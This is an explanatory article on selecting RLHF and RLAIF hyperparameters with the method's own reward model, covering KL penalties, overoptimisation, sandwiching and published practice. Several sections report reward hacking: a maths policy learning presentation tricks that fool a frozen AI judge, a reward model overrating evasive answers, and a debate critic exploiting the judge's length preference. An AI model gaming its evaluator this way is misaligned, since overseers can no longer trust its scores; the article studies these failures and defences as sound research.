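# Choosing RLHF and RLAIF settings with the method's own reward model when no stronger evaluator is available

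## What RLHF and RLAIF settings are, and why a better judge may be missing

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare pairs of responses and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these preferences and can then score any response. Training adjusts the language model, called the policy, so that its responses score higher. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model takes over the comparing or scoring. Developers use both methods for qualities such as helpfulness, tone or harmlessness, which are easier to recognise than to define.

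In both methods, the developer has to choose settings, or hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the policy), the strength of a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, and when to stop training. A run is one training of a policy under one combination of settings, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of the policy from some point in a run. To choose among settings, researchers usually train several policies and compare them using a trusted evaluator, which is a judge they have more reason to trust than the reward model, such as an expert, an answer key or a stronger model. Without one, the developer has only the learned reward, which is the average score the policy's responses receive from the reward model used to train it.

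### From one comparison to a trained policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) follows one example through the whole procedure. The prompt asks who the South African president is, and one response reads "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, so the user should check a recent source. The person comparing them preferred the second. The responses here came from two different models, but in ordinary RLHF a developer often samples both from the starting model, which has already been trained to imitate human-written demonstrations. A dataset holds many such comparisons. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) uses one with 92,000 comparisons of Reddit post summaries.

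The reward model has to turn these verdicts into scores. The standard link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores. Write x for the prompt, A for the preferred response, B for the other, and r for the score:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the Ramaphosa answer scores 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5, the model predicts the observed preference with probability 0.82. Fitting the reward model means minimising the logistic loss, −log σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), averaged over all comparisons. The loss in this example is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.70, and fitting would raise the Ramaphosa score relative to the Zuma score. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the loss, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. The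 absolute level of a learned reward therefore has no meaning, and an average of 3 from one reward model is not better than an average of 2 from another.

With the reward model fixed, reinforcement learning begins. The policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers a little more likely and low-scoring ones less so, limiting the size of each step. The objective is

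expected reward − β × KL( policy ‖ starting model ).

KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of the starting model. One estimates it, in nats, by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the natural logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. The second term is the KL penalty, and β is its coefficient. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation, and a policy that moves too far can produce bad responses that score well. The learned reward then keeps rising while true quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

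Liu and colleagues also give the exact policy that would maximise this objective. It multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. If two responses were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 1.5, the higher-scoring one ends up about 4.5 times as likely as the other with β at 1, and more than three million times as likely with β at 0.1. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the formula shows that β is hard to guess because it appears in an exponent. A suitable β also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

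### The settings

Some settings apply to the reward model, such as which pretrained model to build it from, how many passes to make over the comparisons, the learning rate and the batch size. Lee and colleagues trained theirs for two to three epochs (full passes over the data), until loss and accuracy levelled off. Reward models have their own test, preference accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the response the labeller preferred. Lee and colleagues used it to choose between two ways of initialising the reward model for summaries, which reached 79.3% and 78.7%. However, the test covers only part of what matters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the goal is a good policy, which often doesn't require a perfectly accurate reward model.

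A second group of settings controls policy training: the learning rate, β, the batch size, the number of responses sampled per prompt, and the randomness of the sampling. Published values differ widely. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) documents a reproduction of an early summarisation experiment. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) describes a test bed in which models can stand in for human labellers. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) studies how to rescale the reward.

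| Work | Learning rate | β | Batch size | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The N+ Implementation Details* | 0.000003 | 0.05 | 512 | 1,000,000 episodes |
| Lee and colleagues | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 128 | 8 epochs |
| *AlpacaFarm* | 0.00001 (peak) | 0.02 with human feedback, 0.002 with simulated | 512 | 390 steps |
| *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations* | 0.000005 | 0.2 | 32 | 20,000 steps |

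The values of β span a factor of 100, partly because reward scales differ and partly because the formulas differ. Lee and colleagues multiply the reward by 1 − β, so their 0.05 corresponds to about 0.053 in the formula above. The number of samples per prompt matters most in newer algorithms that compare several answers to the same question; *Echo Chamber* (2025) used eight.

The remaining setting is when to stop training. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of response length in RLHF, sets the number of steps separately for each dataset, generally between 150 and 200. This choice depends on the strength of the penalty, because a weak penalty with an early stop and a strong penalty with a late one may both keep the policy close to the starting model. *AlpacaFarm* notes that the right β depends on both the stopping rule and the scale of the reward.

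Five learning rates and five values of β make 25 runs, and ten checkpoints from each make 250 policies. At the 32 GPU-hours per run that *A Long Way to Go* reports for its modest models, the runs would take 800 GPU-hours, which is manageable. But someone still has to judge which of the 250 policies is best, and the choice matters. *InfoRM* (2024), which proposes a new kind of reward model, compared its policy with others trained with an ordinary reward model under several settings, using GPT-4 as the judge. On helpfulness prompts, its policy won 64.1% of comparisons against an opponent trained with no KL penalty and 49.0% against one trained with a higher learning rate and a weak penalty, a difference of 15 points from the opponent's settings alone.

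### What changes with AI feedback

Standard RLAIF changes only the source of the comparisons. Lee and colleagues showed a language model the prompt and two responses, asked which was better, and recorded the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2". They then repeated the question with the responses in reverse order and averaged the results, because the labelling models favoured a position. The smallest model picked the same position after the swap in 56% of cases, and the largest in 18%. A reward model learns from the resulting soft labels, such as 0.6 to 0.4, and the rest of training is unchanged. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labelling costs less than a tenth as much as human annotation.

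They also tried direct RLAIF, which has no reward model. The judge instead rates each response from 1 to 10 while the policy trains. The reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each and rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. This removes the reward model's settings, but the developer now has to choose a judge, word its instructions, and decide how often to sample it and whether to keep it frozen or let it change. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) sampled its judge eight times per response and used the share of favourable votes as the reward. In the "live" version that *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tests, the policy grades its own answers with its current parameters, so the grading standard changes during training.

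### Who could judge the result

Some evaluators are much more reliable than others. An answer key or automatic checker is the most reliable, but these exist mainly for tasks such as mathematics and coding, and even there they cover only a narrow part of quality. An expert with enough time is the next most reliable. Ordinary raters are less reliable than their reputation as the gold standard suggests. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which people checking summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. Raters from the pool that supplied the training comparisons can catch mistakes that the reward model added, but probably not the ones they made themselves as labellers. A stronger language model may be more or less reliable than such raters, depending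 on the task. The reward model or AI judge that trained the policy is the least reliable, because training has pushed the policy towards whatever that judge overrates.

Researchers have mostly tuned with an evaluator from higher in this order. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, compared values of β by human ratings and found that 0 and 2 both gave poor results, with the best values around 0.01 to 0.02. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) chose 0.02 and 0.03 using the gold reward, the score of a fixed model that stands in for true quality in simulated experiments. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints with high learned reward on fresh prompts, had a separate language model compare each with the starting model, and read a dozen examples themselves before picking one.

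A developer may lack a better judge because the policy is already the strongest model available. Kenton and colleagues consider it natural for each generation of models to judge the next during training, which almost inevitably makes the judge weaker than the policy. They imitated this with a judge that could solve 66.7% of their validation problems itself; the policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. A judge can still be useful in training without being stronger than the policy. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint, and people still preferred the trained policy's responses to those of the supervised baseline 66% of the time, though it took human evaluation to establish this. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) observes that schemes in which a model trains on its own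 judgements also tend to keep some human input, such as human-written prompts or an initial round of supervised training.

In other cases, the task itself is hard to judge. Kenton and colleagues list summaries of very long documents or of a coding agent's activity, open-ended research, and questions that depend on contested values. Experts may disagree about the answers or be unable to check them at all. Casper and colleagues consider this one of the fundamental limits of RLHF and expect it to get worse as models surpass people, because nobody knows how to model the mistakes people will make when judging such systems.

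Cost is the most common obstacle. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) tested only nine reward models through full training and human comparison, because the process was "exceedingly expensive". Lee and colleagues gathered about 18,000 individual ratings to compare a few finished policies, and nobody is likely to repeat that for 250 checkpoints.

### Sandwiching

An experimenter who studies tuning without a trusted evaluator still needs a way to tell whether the tuning worked. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a method called sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then asks the less capable group to train the model to the more capable group's standard. For example, people who cannot program might train a coding model, or people who know only one of two languages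 might train a translation model.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), the non-experts may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts wrote earlier. They work on the model until they are convinced that it performs well, and the experts grade it only after that. The researchers may then revise the general technique and start another cycle, but their goal is a technique that succeeds "on the first attempt", without the experts' feedback. If a task has an answer key, it can replace the experts in the final grading.

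Using the experts' verdict to choose settings would break these rules even if no expert ever corrected a response. Suppose non-clinicians train a medical model, save 250 checkpoints, have doctors grade them all and report the best. The doctors have contributed fewer than eight bits of information (log₂ 250), but their grades determine when training stops and how far the policy moves, which the non-clinicians could not judge. The experiment would then be evidence about how the method works when doctors are available. In the comments on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra endorsed the strict reading, with experts "completely and totally absent from the training process". The post's appendix explains that a technique that never drew on the experts' knowledge has some chance of still working once models surpass every expert.

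Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured how much this kind of help improves results. They trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and reported the share of the performance gap recovered, which is 0% for a strong model no better than its weak supervisor and 100% for one as good as a strong model trained on correct labels. On language tasks, using the correct labels to choose when to stop training recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, and 10 more than using the weak labels to choose. They call stopping by the correct labels cheating and say it is not a valid method. Where the strong model far outclassed its supervisor, ideal stopping added about 15 points to plain training but only about 5 to a version with an extra term that lets the strong model trust its own confident answers. An experimenter who let the correct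 labels pick the stopping point would therefore favor plain training by about 10 points when comparing the two.

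## How settings are chosen with the learned reward model

A developer without a trusted evaluator can still rank policies by their learned reward. The procedure is ordinary hyperparameter search, with the reward model's score in place of test accuracy:

1. Choose a grid of settings, and set aside validation prompts that no run will train on.
2. Train one policy for each combination, all from the same starting model and against the same reward model, and save checkpoints along the way.
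3. Sample a response from every checkpoint to every validation prompt.
4. Score the responses with the reward model and average the scores for each checkpoint. This average is the validation reward.
5. Keep the run and checkpoint with the highest average.

In direct RLAIF, the judge's ratings replace the reward model's scores. A developer can also penalise the average score by subtracting β times the KL divergence. The result is the training objective, measured on new prompts.

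With the 250 checkpoints from the earlier example and 1,000 validation prompts, the procedure needs 250,000 responses and no human readers. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, each checkpoint's average has a standard error of about 0.03, so a gap of 0.05 between two checkpoints could easily be due to chance.

### Settings that the score can compare

The procedure works best for settings that affect how well training optimises a fixed objective, such as the learning rate and the batch size. The reason comes from the formula given earlier for the best possible policy, or ideal policy. With p₀(y) for the starting model's probability of response y, the ideal policy gives that response the probability

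p₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is the sum of p₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all responses.

Physicists call this a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered results from control theory. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that no other policy does as well on the penalised objective.

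*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that any other policy's penalised objective equals β log Z minus β times the policy's KL divergence from the ideal one. β log Z is the same for runs with the same β and reward model, so the run with the higher penalised objective is closer to the ideal policy. Comparing runs this way therefore identifies the learning rate that best optimises the objective, but doesn't show whether the objective was worth optimising. The plain average score is less reliable because a run can raise it by moving further from the reference policy than its β justifies.

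The developer cannot use the score to choose the settings of the reward model itself, because averages from different reward models are not comparable. AI judges have the same problem, since an instruction that makes the judge more lenient raises every rating without improving any response. The developer has to choose the reward model or judge by some other test, such as preference accuracy.

### Why the score favours the weakest KL penalty

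The score can rank values of β, but in theory the ranking is known before any training. Take a single prompt and write λ for 1/β, so that a larger λ means a weaker penalty. Differentiating log Z with respect to λ gives the ideal policy's expected reward, and differentiating again gives the variance of the reward under that policy. Therefore

d(expected reward) / dλ = variance of the reward ≥ 0.

A small increase in λ moves probability towards responses that score above the current average and away from those that score below it, so the average rises unless all the responses have the same score. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) gives this proof and shows that the KL divergence rises too, at a rate of λ times the variance. (That paper and several others write β for what is 1/β here, so a larger β in their formulas means a weaker penalty.)

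Subtracting the penalty doesn't help. The best attainable penalised objective is β log Z, as *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) derives in its own notation. Its derivative with respect to β is

log Z − (expected reward)/β = −KL( ideal policy ‖ starting model ).

KL divergence is never negative, so raising the penalty weight β lowers the objective of every policy except the starting model, whose divergence is zero. The best objective therefore falls as β rises.

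Real training doesn't reach the ideal policy, but the result also holds if training can only find the best policy in some limited set. Let R₁ and K₁ be the reward and KL divergence of the best policy at β₁, and R₂ and K₂ those of the best policy at a larger value, β₂. Each policy is the best at its own β, so

R₁ − β₁K₁ ≥ R₂ − β₁K₂ and R₂ − β₂K₂ ≥ R₁ − β₂K₁.

Adding the two inequalities gives (β₂ − β₁)(K₁ − K₂) ≥ 0, so K₁ is at least K₂. The left-hand inequality then implies that R₁ is at least R₂. Exceptions arise when training fails to find the best policy, for example because a run with a weak penalty becomes unstable, or when the gains don't carry over to the validation prompts.

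For example, suppose the starting model is asked who the South African president is. It gives the name alone 60% of the time, the name with advice to check a recent source 39% of the time, and a long, polished answer that never names anyone 1% of the time. The reward model scores these responses 1, 2 and 3, while a careful reader would score them 1, 2 and 0, so the reward model overrates the evasive answer. The table shows the ideal policy for three values of β.

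| Policy | Name only | Name and advice | Evasive | Learned reward | KL (nats) | Penalised objective | Reader's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.0% | 39.0% | 1.0% | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.38 |
| β = 1 | 34.6% | 61.1% | 4.3% | 1.70 | 0.15 | 1.55 | 1.57 |
| β = 0.5 | 14.9% | 71.5% | 13.6% | 1.99 | 0.58 | 1.70 | 1.58 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 3.00 | 4.59 | 2.54 | 0.00 |

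The learned reward and the penalised objective are both highest at β = 0.1, where the policy almost always evades the question. The reader would choose β = 0.5, with β = 1 a close second.

The proof holds whether or not the reward model is accurate. If the reward model were perfect, the smallest β would be the right choice. But the validation reward contains the same errors that the penalty guards against, so it can't be used to decide how strong the penalty should be.

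Choosing when to stop training poses a similar problem, although no theorem covers it exactly. Training pushes the learned reward up, so a late checkpoint usually has the highest validation reward, unless the run has levelled off or become unstable. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. An extra response can never lower that maximum, so choosing n by that score always favours the largest n.

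### Comparing runs at equal KL divergence

The usual fix is to compare policies that have moved equally far from the starting model. The developer measures each checkpoint's validation reward and its KL divergence from the starting model, plots reward against KL for each run, and compares the runs at the same KL. Alternatively, the developer can set a KL budget and keep the highest-scoring policy within it. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) formulates the problem this way, as maximising expected reward under a limit on KL.

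Holding the penalty strength β equal would not achieve the same thing when the reward models differ. Phan and colleagues calculated the exact optimal policy for a toy problem with eight possible outputs and four sets of rewards, all between 0 and 1. At the same β, the policy moved only a little when the high rewards went to outputs that were already common, and much further when they went to rare ones.

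A comparison at equal KL can settle which learning rate or training algorithm gains more learned reward for the same drift, but not how much drift to allow. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) points out that the ideal policies for different values of β together trace the best possible trade-off between reward and KL, so fixing the KL fixes β. The slope of this curve at each point is β itself (the variance of the learned reward divided by λ times that variance, where λ = 1/β). More drift therefore always raises the learned reward, though at a falling rate, until only the top-scoring responses remain. To pick a point on the curve, the developer has to decide how much learned reward each additional nat of drift must add, which is the same as choosing β.

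Policies with equal KL can also differ greatly in quality. In the example above, a policy could give the name alone 10% of the time, give the name with advice 90% of the time, and never evade. Its KL divergence would be 0.57, almost the same as the ideal policy's for β = 0.5. It would lose the comparison because its learned reward is lower, 1.90 against 1.99, but the reader's average is higher, 1.90 against 1.58. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) saw a related effect in simulated experiments, where a KL penalty raised the learned reward at a given KL without measurably raising the gold reward.

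### How OpenAI and Meta used reward-model scores

OpenAI used reward-model scores to select several InstructGPT models. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the team chose its final supervised models, which were trained only to imitate demonstrations, by their reward-model scores on validation prompts. They tried seven learning rates for each of the two smaller models and five for the largest. They also varied the number of epochs and settled on 16. Loss on held-out demonstrations, the usual criterion, got worse after one epoch, but longer training raised both the reward-model score and human ratings. The team found that the score predicted human preferences better than the loss did.

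The team chose checkpoints in the same way for two of its baselines, which were GPT-3 models fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions. For FLAN, the score levelled off after about 400,000 examples, and the team kept the highest-scoring checkpoint, at 896,000. Two authors also competed to write the best prompt prefix for the plain GPT-3 baseline, and the prefix with the highest reward-model score won.

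None of these candidates had trained against the reward model. A supervised model has had no chance to learn what the reward model overrates, so the score is a much more independent test of a supervised model than of an RLHF policy. The finding that the score predicts human preference therefore doesn't apply to choosing β or a stopping point for RLHF. The team compared values of β using human ratings, as described earlier.

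Meta went further with Llama 2's chat models, which it trained in five rounds of RLHF. To choose among several variants in each round, the developers first looked at scores from their latest reward models, "to save costs and increase iteration speed", according to *Llama 2* (2023). This is much closer to the procedure above, because the variants had been trained on reward-model scores. When training with PPO, the team set β to 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. They trained for 200 to 400 iterations and used evaluations on held-out prompts to decide when to stop.

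However, Meta could also check the results with human raters. Three annotators rated responses on a seven-point scale, and the reward models' scores agreed well with the ratings overall. Human evaluators then compared the major versions with other companies' models on more than 4,000 prompts. When collecting the next batch of preference data, the team sampled responses from both the new model and the previous one, so annotators also compared the two versions at no extra cost.

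The developers also scored responses with a more general reward model, trained on a variety of open-source preference data, to check whether their own had drifted from human preferences. They saw no divergence and suggested that the repeated updates may have helped prevent it. This is plausible, since new comparisons can expose responses that the previous reward model overrated.

The Llama 2 chat models beat ChatGPT by a wider margin when the judge was Meta's own reward model than when it was GPT-4, although the latest version still won more than 60% of the time under GPT-4. Llama 2 is therefore good evidence that a learned reward model can guide choices made between rounds of human comparison, but weak evidence about a developer who has no such rounds.

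### Tuning with an outside judge

Other researchers use a stronger language model to choose the settings. *InfoRM* uses GPT-4 to compare its method with opponents trained at a range of settings, and a lower win rate for InfoRM means a stronger opponent. On helpfulness prompts, against opponents with no KL penalty, the win rate was 64.1% when the opponent's learning rate was 0.0000001, 54.5% at 0.0000005 and 59.9% at 0.000001, so changing the learning rate alone moved the result by about ten points.

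The paper's appendix also reports results for different values of β, with the learning rate fixed at 0.0000005. The table gives InfoRM's win rate (%) on three sets of prompts.

| Opponent's β | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62.0 | 59.9 | 40.1 |
| 0.05 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 44.1 |
| 0.01 | 54.4 | 51.3 | 43.6 |
| 0.001 | 49.0 | 44.3 | 38.5 |
| 0.0001 | 52.9 | 51.2 | 43.1 |
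| 0 (no penalty) | 54.5 | 54.2 | 45.1 |

On all three sets, the strongest opponent had a β of 0.001. The theory predicts that choosing by learned reward would lead to no penalty, which gives InfoRM 5.5 to 9.9 more points than a β of 0.001 does. On the helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, the strongest penalty, a β of 0.1, was even worse than no penalty. The figures have no error bars, and between 27% and 44% of these comparisons were ties, so the smaller differences may be noise. For developers without such a judge, the paper proposes using an outlier detector to guide the choice of settings.

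Researchers also use outside judges to tune methods designed to work without them. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts from models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to preference comparisons without a separate reward model. The ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the model before DPO training serves as an implicit reward. Chen and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt, used this reward to pick the best and the worst, and trained the policy on the resulting pairs.

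They describe the gains as achieved "without relying on external feedback", which is true of the new training labels but not of the settings. For each method and model, they chose a β of 0.01 or 0.1 by the score on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses with its own. They used the same benchmark to choose how much of the original preference data to mix in. For Zephyr, the win rate was 18.9% with none of the original data, 20.7% with half, and 13.4% with only the original data. For a Llama 3 model, the best share was a tenth, and using half, as for Zephyr, would have lowered the score by about four points.

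To check that they had not just fitted one benchmark, Chen and colleagues also used Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical queries with a different judge. They chose the share of original data on each benchmark and tested it on the other, and report that the chosen value always did best. But some of the margins were very small. On Arena-Hard, the Llama 3 model scored 39.1 both with a tenth of the original data and with none. The outside judge's scores also indicated when to stop training, because in a third round the AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 20.7% to 14.0% for Zephyr and from 27.6% to 20.6% for Llama 3.

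Chen and colleagues chose the strength of a length penalty without using a judge. The implicit reward favoured long responses, and the preferred response in each pair was on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected one. They adjusted the penalty until the average difference was close to zero. For Zephyr, with none of the original data, this gave a win rate of 18.9%, compared with 13.3% without the penalty and 14.4% with a penalty twice as strong. The win rate corrects for length, which favours such an adjustment, but the poor result for the stronger penalty suggests that the target was sensible. The approach worked because they knew which error to look for and could measure it directly.

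In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) again relied on an outside benchmark, even though a reward model scored every response in their training data. They averaged its scores for each prompt to estimate how hard the prompt was, and found that training on only the easiest prompts gave better policies. They suggest using a benchmark such as AlpacaEval 2 to decide what share of the prompts to keep. One of their models did best on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on the easiest 30%, with a length-controlled win rate of 38.9%, compared with 34.4% for the full dataset. The gain on Arena-Hard was smaller, from 38.8% to 40.1%.

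## Why held-out prompts do not give an independent check

In ordinary supervised learning, developers validate a model on held-out examples with known correct answers, and a model that has only memorised its training data does badly on them. Developers who choose settings by validation reward also use held-out data, but they hold out only the prompts. The same reward model scores the policy's responses in both training and validation.

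In RLHF, "validation" can mean at least three checks. A developer can use the reward model used in training to score the policy's responses to new prompts, test that reward model on new preference comparisons, or ask a new evaluator to judge the policy's responses.

| Check | What is new | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation reward | The prompts | Gains that exist only on the training prompts | Anything the reward model overrates everywhere |
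| Preference accuracy | The comparisons | Disagreement between the reward model and the labellers | Errors on other kinds of response, and the labellers' own mistakes |
| New evaluator | The judge | Errors that the new judge doesn't share | Errors that both judges share |

### What new prompts can detect

Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an error made by the reward model. Then

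training reward − validation reward = (difference in quality) + (difference in error),

where each difference is the average on training prompts minus the average on validation prompts. A large gap means that the policy has learned something that works only on the training prompts, such as memorised answers.

A policy can also learn a behavior that the reward model overrates on every prompt. In the earlier South African example, the reward model gave the evasive answer its highest score, 3. If it makes the same mistake about other countries, a policy that always evades will average 3 on both sets of prompts, while a careful reader would give it 0 on both. The difference between the two sets is zero under either scoring, so the gap is zero, as it would be for a policy that answered every question well.

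In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found almost identical rewards on training and test prompts, which they attributed to training for only six epochs. Some of their reward models still tended to cause overoptimisation.

### Rising reward and falling accuracy on held-out problems

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this failure in August 2026. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on half of a set of mathematics problems and kept the other half for validation. The problems were similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, served as the judge and stayed frozen throughout. It read each problem and the policy's written solution, but not the policy's private reasoning, and voted on whether the final answer was correct.

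The researchers withheld an answer key from this training and used it only to measure accuracy. For comparison, they trained another policy with the answer key as the reward, a method called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR).

With the judge as the only source of reward, accuracy on the held-out problems rose to a peak of 72.6% and then fell, while the reward on those same problems kept rising. The judge also became steadily worse at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones, as measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and around 0 for one that guesses. The policy had learned ways of presenting its work that raised the reward whether or not the answer was right. The most prominent one appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to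 500 and became more superficial.

A developer who kept the checkpoint with the highest validation reward would therefore have chosen one well past the peak. Comparing training and validation reward would not have helped either. The gap between them was much smaller with the judge than with the answer key, so the policy exploiting its judge appeared to overfit less than the one learning from correct answers.

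Some simple arithmetic shows why this can happen. Let a be the policy's accuracy, t the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts, and f the share of incorrect solutions that it accepts. Leaving aside penalties for bad formatting,

expected reward = a·t + (1 − a)·f.

Suppose a judge accepts a fraction t of correct solutions and a fraction f of incorrect ones, and these rates are the same on training and validation problems. The gap in reward between the two sets then equals (t − f) times the gap in accuracy. An answer key has t = 1 and f = 0, so the two gaps are equal. If the judge instead accepts 95% of correct solutions and 85% of incorrect ones, and accuracy is 80% in training and 70% in validation, the rewards are 0.93 and 0.92. The ten-point gap in accuracy becomes a one-point gap in reward, and there would be no gap in reward if the judge accepted everything.

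Kenton and colleagues offer a different explanation, which may also be true. They suspect that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to the question, so learning to fool the judge generalises more easily. When they repeated the training with a fifth of the problems, the gap between training and validation reward grew a great deal with the answer key but only a little with the judge, even though accuracy on held-out problems again suffered. If they are right, a few prompts on which the judge is easy to fool could teach the policy a habit that it applies everywhere. They still say they don't fully understand why the gap is small with the judge.

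### How a critic preserved the peak

The researchers' remedy was debate, in which a critic writes a short critique of the policy's solution and the judge reads both before voting. If six of the judge's eight votes favour the solution, the solver receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The same model is both solver and critic, with different prompts, and training improves it at both roles.

In ordinary RLAIF, the policy is not penalised for an error that the judge misses. In debate, the critic is rewarded for pointing out the error, which should make it less rewarding for the solver. The critic also improves along with the solver, while the judge stays the same. Training the critic seems to matter, since early experiments with frozen critics did no better than the baseline. Under debate, the judge's ability to recognise correct solutions stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its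 peak for many more steps.

| Source of reward | Runs | Peak validation accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | Accuracy falls |
| Judge with critic | 4 | 74.7% | Accuracy holds |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline's peak and the answer key's. But the researchers used the answer key to locate these peaks, so a developer without one could not tell when the baseline reached 72.6%. For such a developer, sustained high accuracy matters more than the extra two points because it means stopping late does little harm.

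The critic wasn't especially honest. Its default instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the solution losing, and by late in training it rarely conceded. It found real gaps in the solver's reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems. In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques, exploited the judge's preference for long answers, and won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic little room to explain a subtle mistake. Debate therefore adds new settings, such as the length limit, that a developer without an answer key would also have to choose.

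The benefit also depended on the judge. When the researchers turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its replies to under fifty words, the baseline deteriorated faster and a single critique gave less protection. Letting the solver reply to the critique restored accuracy to nearly the level of debate with the standard judge. Two other ideas failed. Asking the judge to compare two solutions led to faster exploitation than asking it to assess one, and making the policy write in short numbered steps lowered the peak.

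The evidence is limited to one kind of mathematics problem and measures only the final answer, so a correct answer reached by bad reasoning counts as a success. On questions of value or open-ended research, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive one. The policy and the judge also come from the same model family, which is not true of an AI system and a human overseer. The researchers acknowledge that their estimate of a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak is too confident, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate also took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the solver and the learning rate was a quarter as high.

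### Preference accuracy and the resulting policy

Testing the reward model on new comparisons is more informative than using it to score responses to new prompts, because the comparisons have labels that the reward model didn't produce. Higher preference accuracy may not lead to a better policy, though, and in 2024 three groups tested whether it does.

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three sizes of T5, an older language model, to write long answers to factual questions. They used reward models of varying accuracy for relevance, factuality and completeness, and found that moderately accurate ones produced better policies than the most accurate ones. The result is weaker than the title suggests because the answers were judged by other reward models rather than people, and these were only about one percentage point more accurate than the best ones used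 in training (77.8% against 77% for factuality, for example). The researchers suggest that the most accurate reward models had overfitted, but overfitting would normally lower accuracy on held-out comparisons.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) ran a more systematic test with ten reward models, trained on the same data but with a different share of the labels reversed for each. Each model served as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, the paper measured a policy's improvement from training on the other model as a share of the improvement from training on the gold model. The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy was a useful guide on average, but reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies.

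*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* was the only one of the three to involve human judges. Its researchers used nine popular reward models to rank 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set of rankings using DPO. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the results. The best policy scored 1216 and the worst 1172, so on the usual Elo scale the best would beat the worst in about 56% of comparisons. The original model scored 1178, and four of the nine trained policies scored slightly below it, although the differences were within the margin of error.

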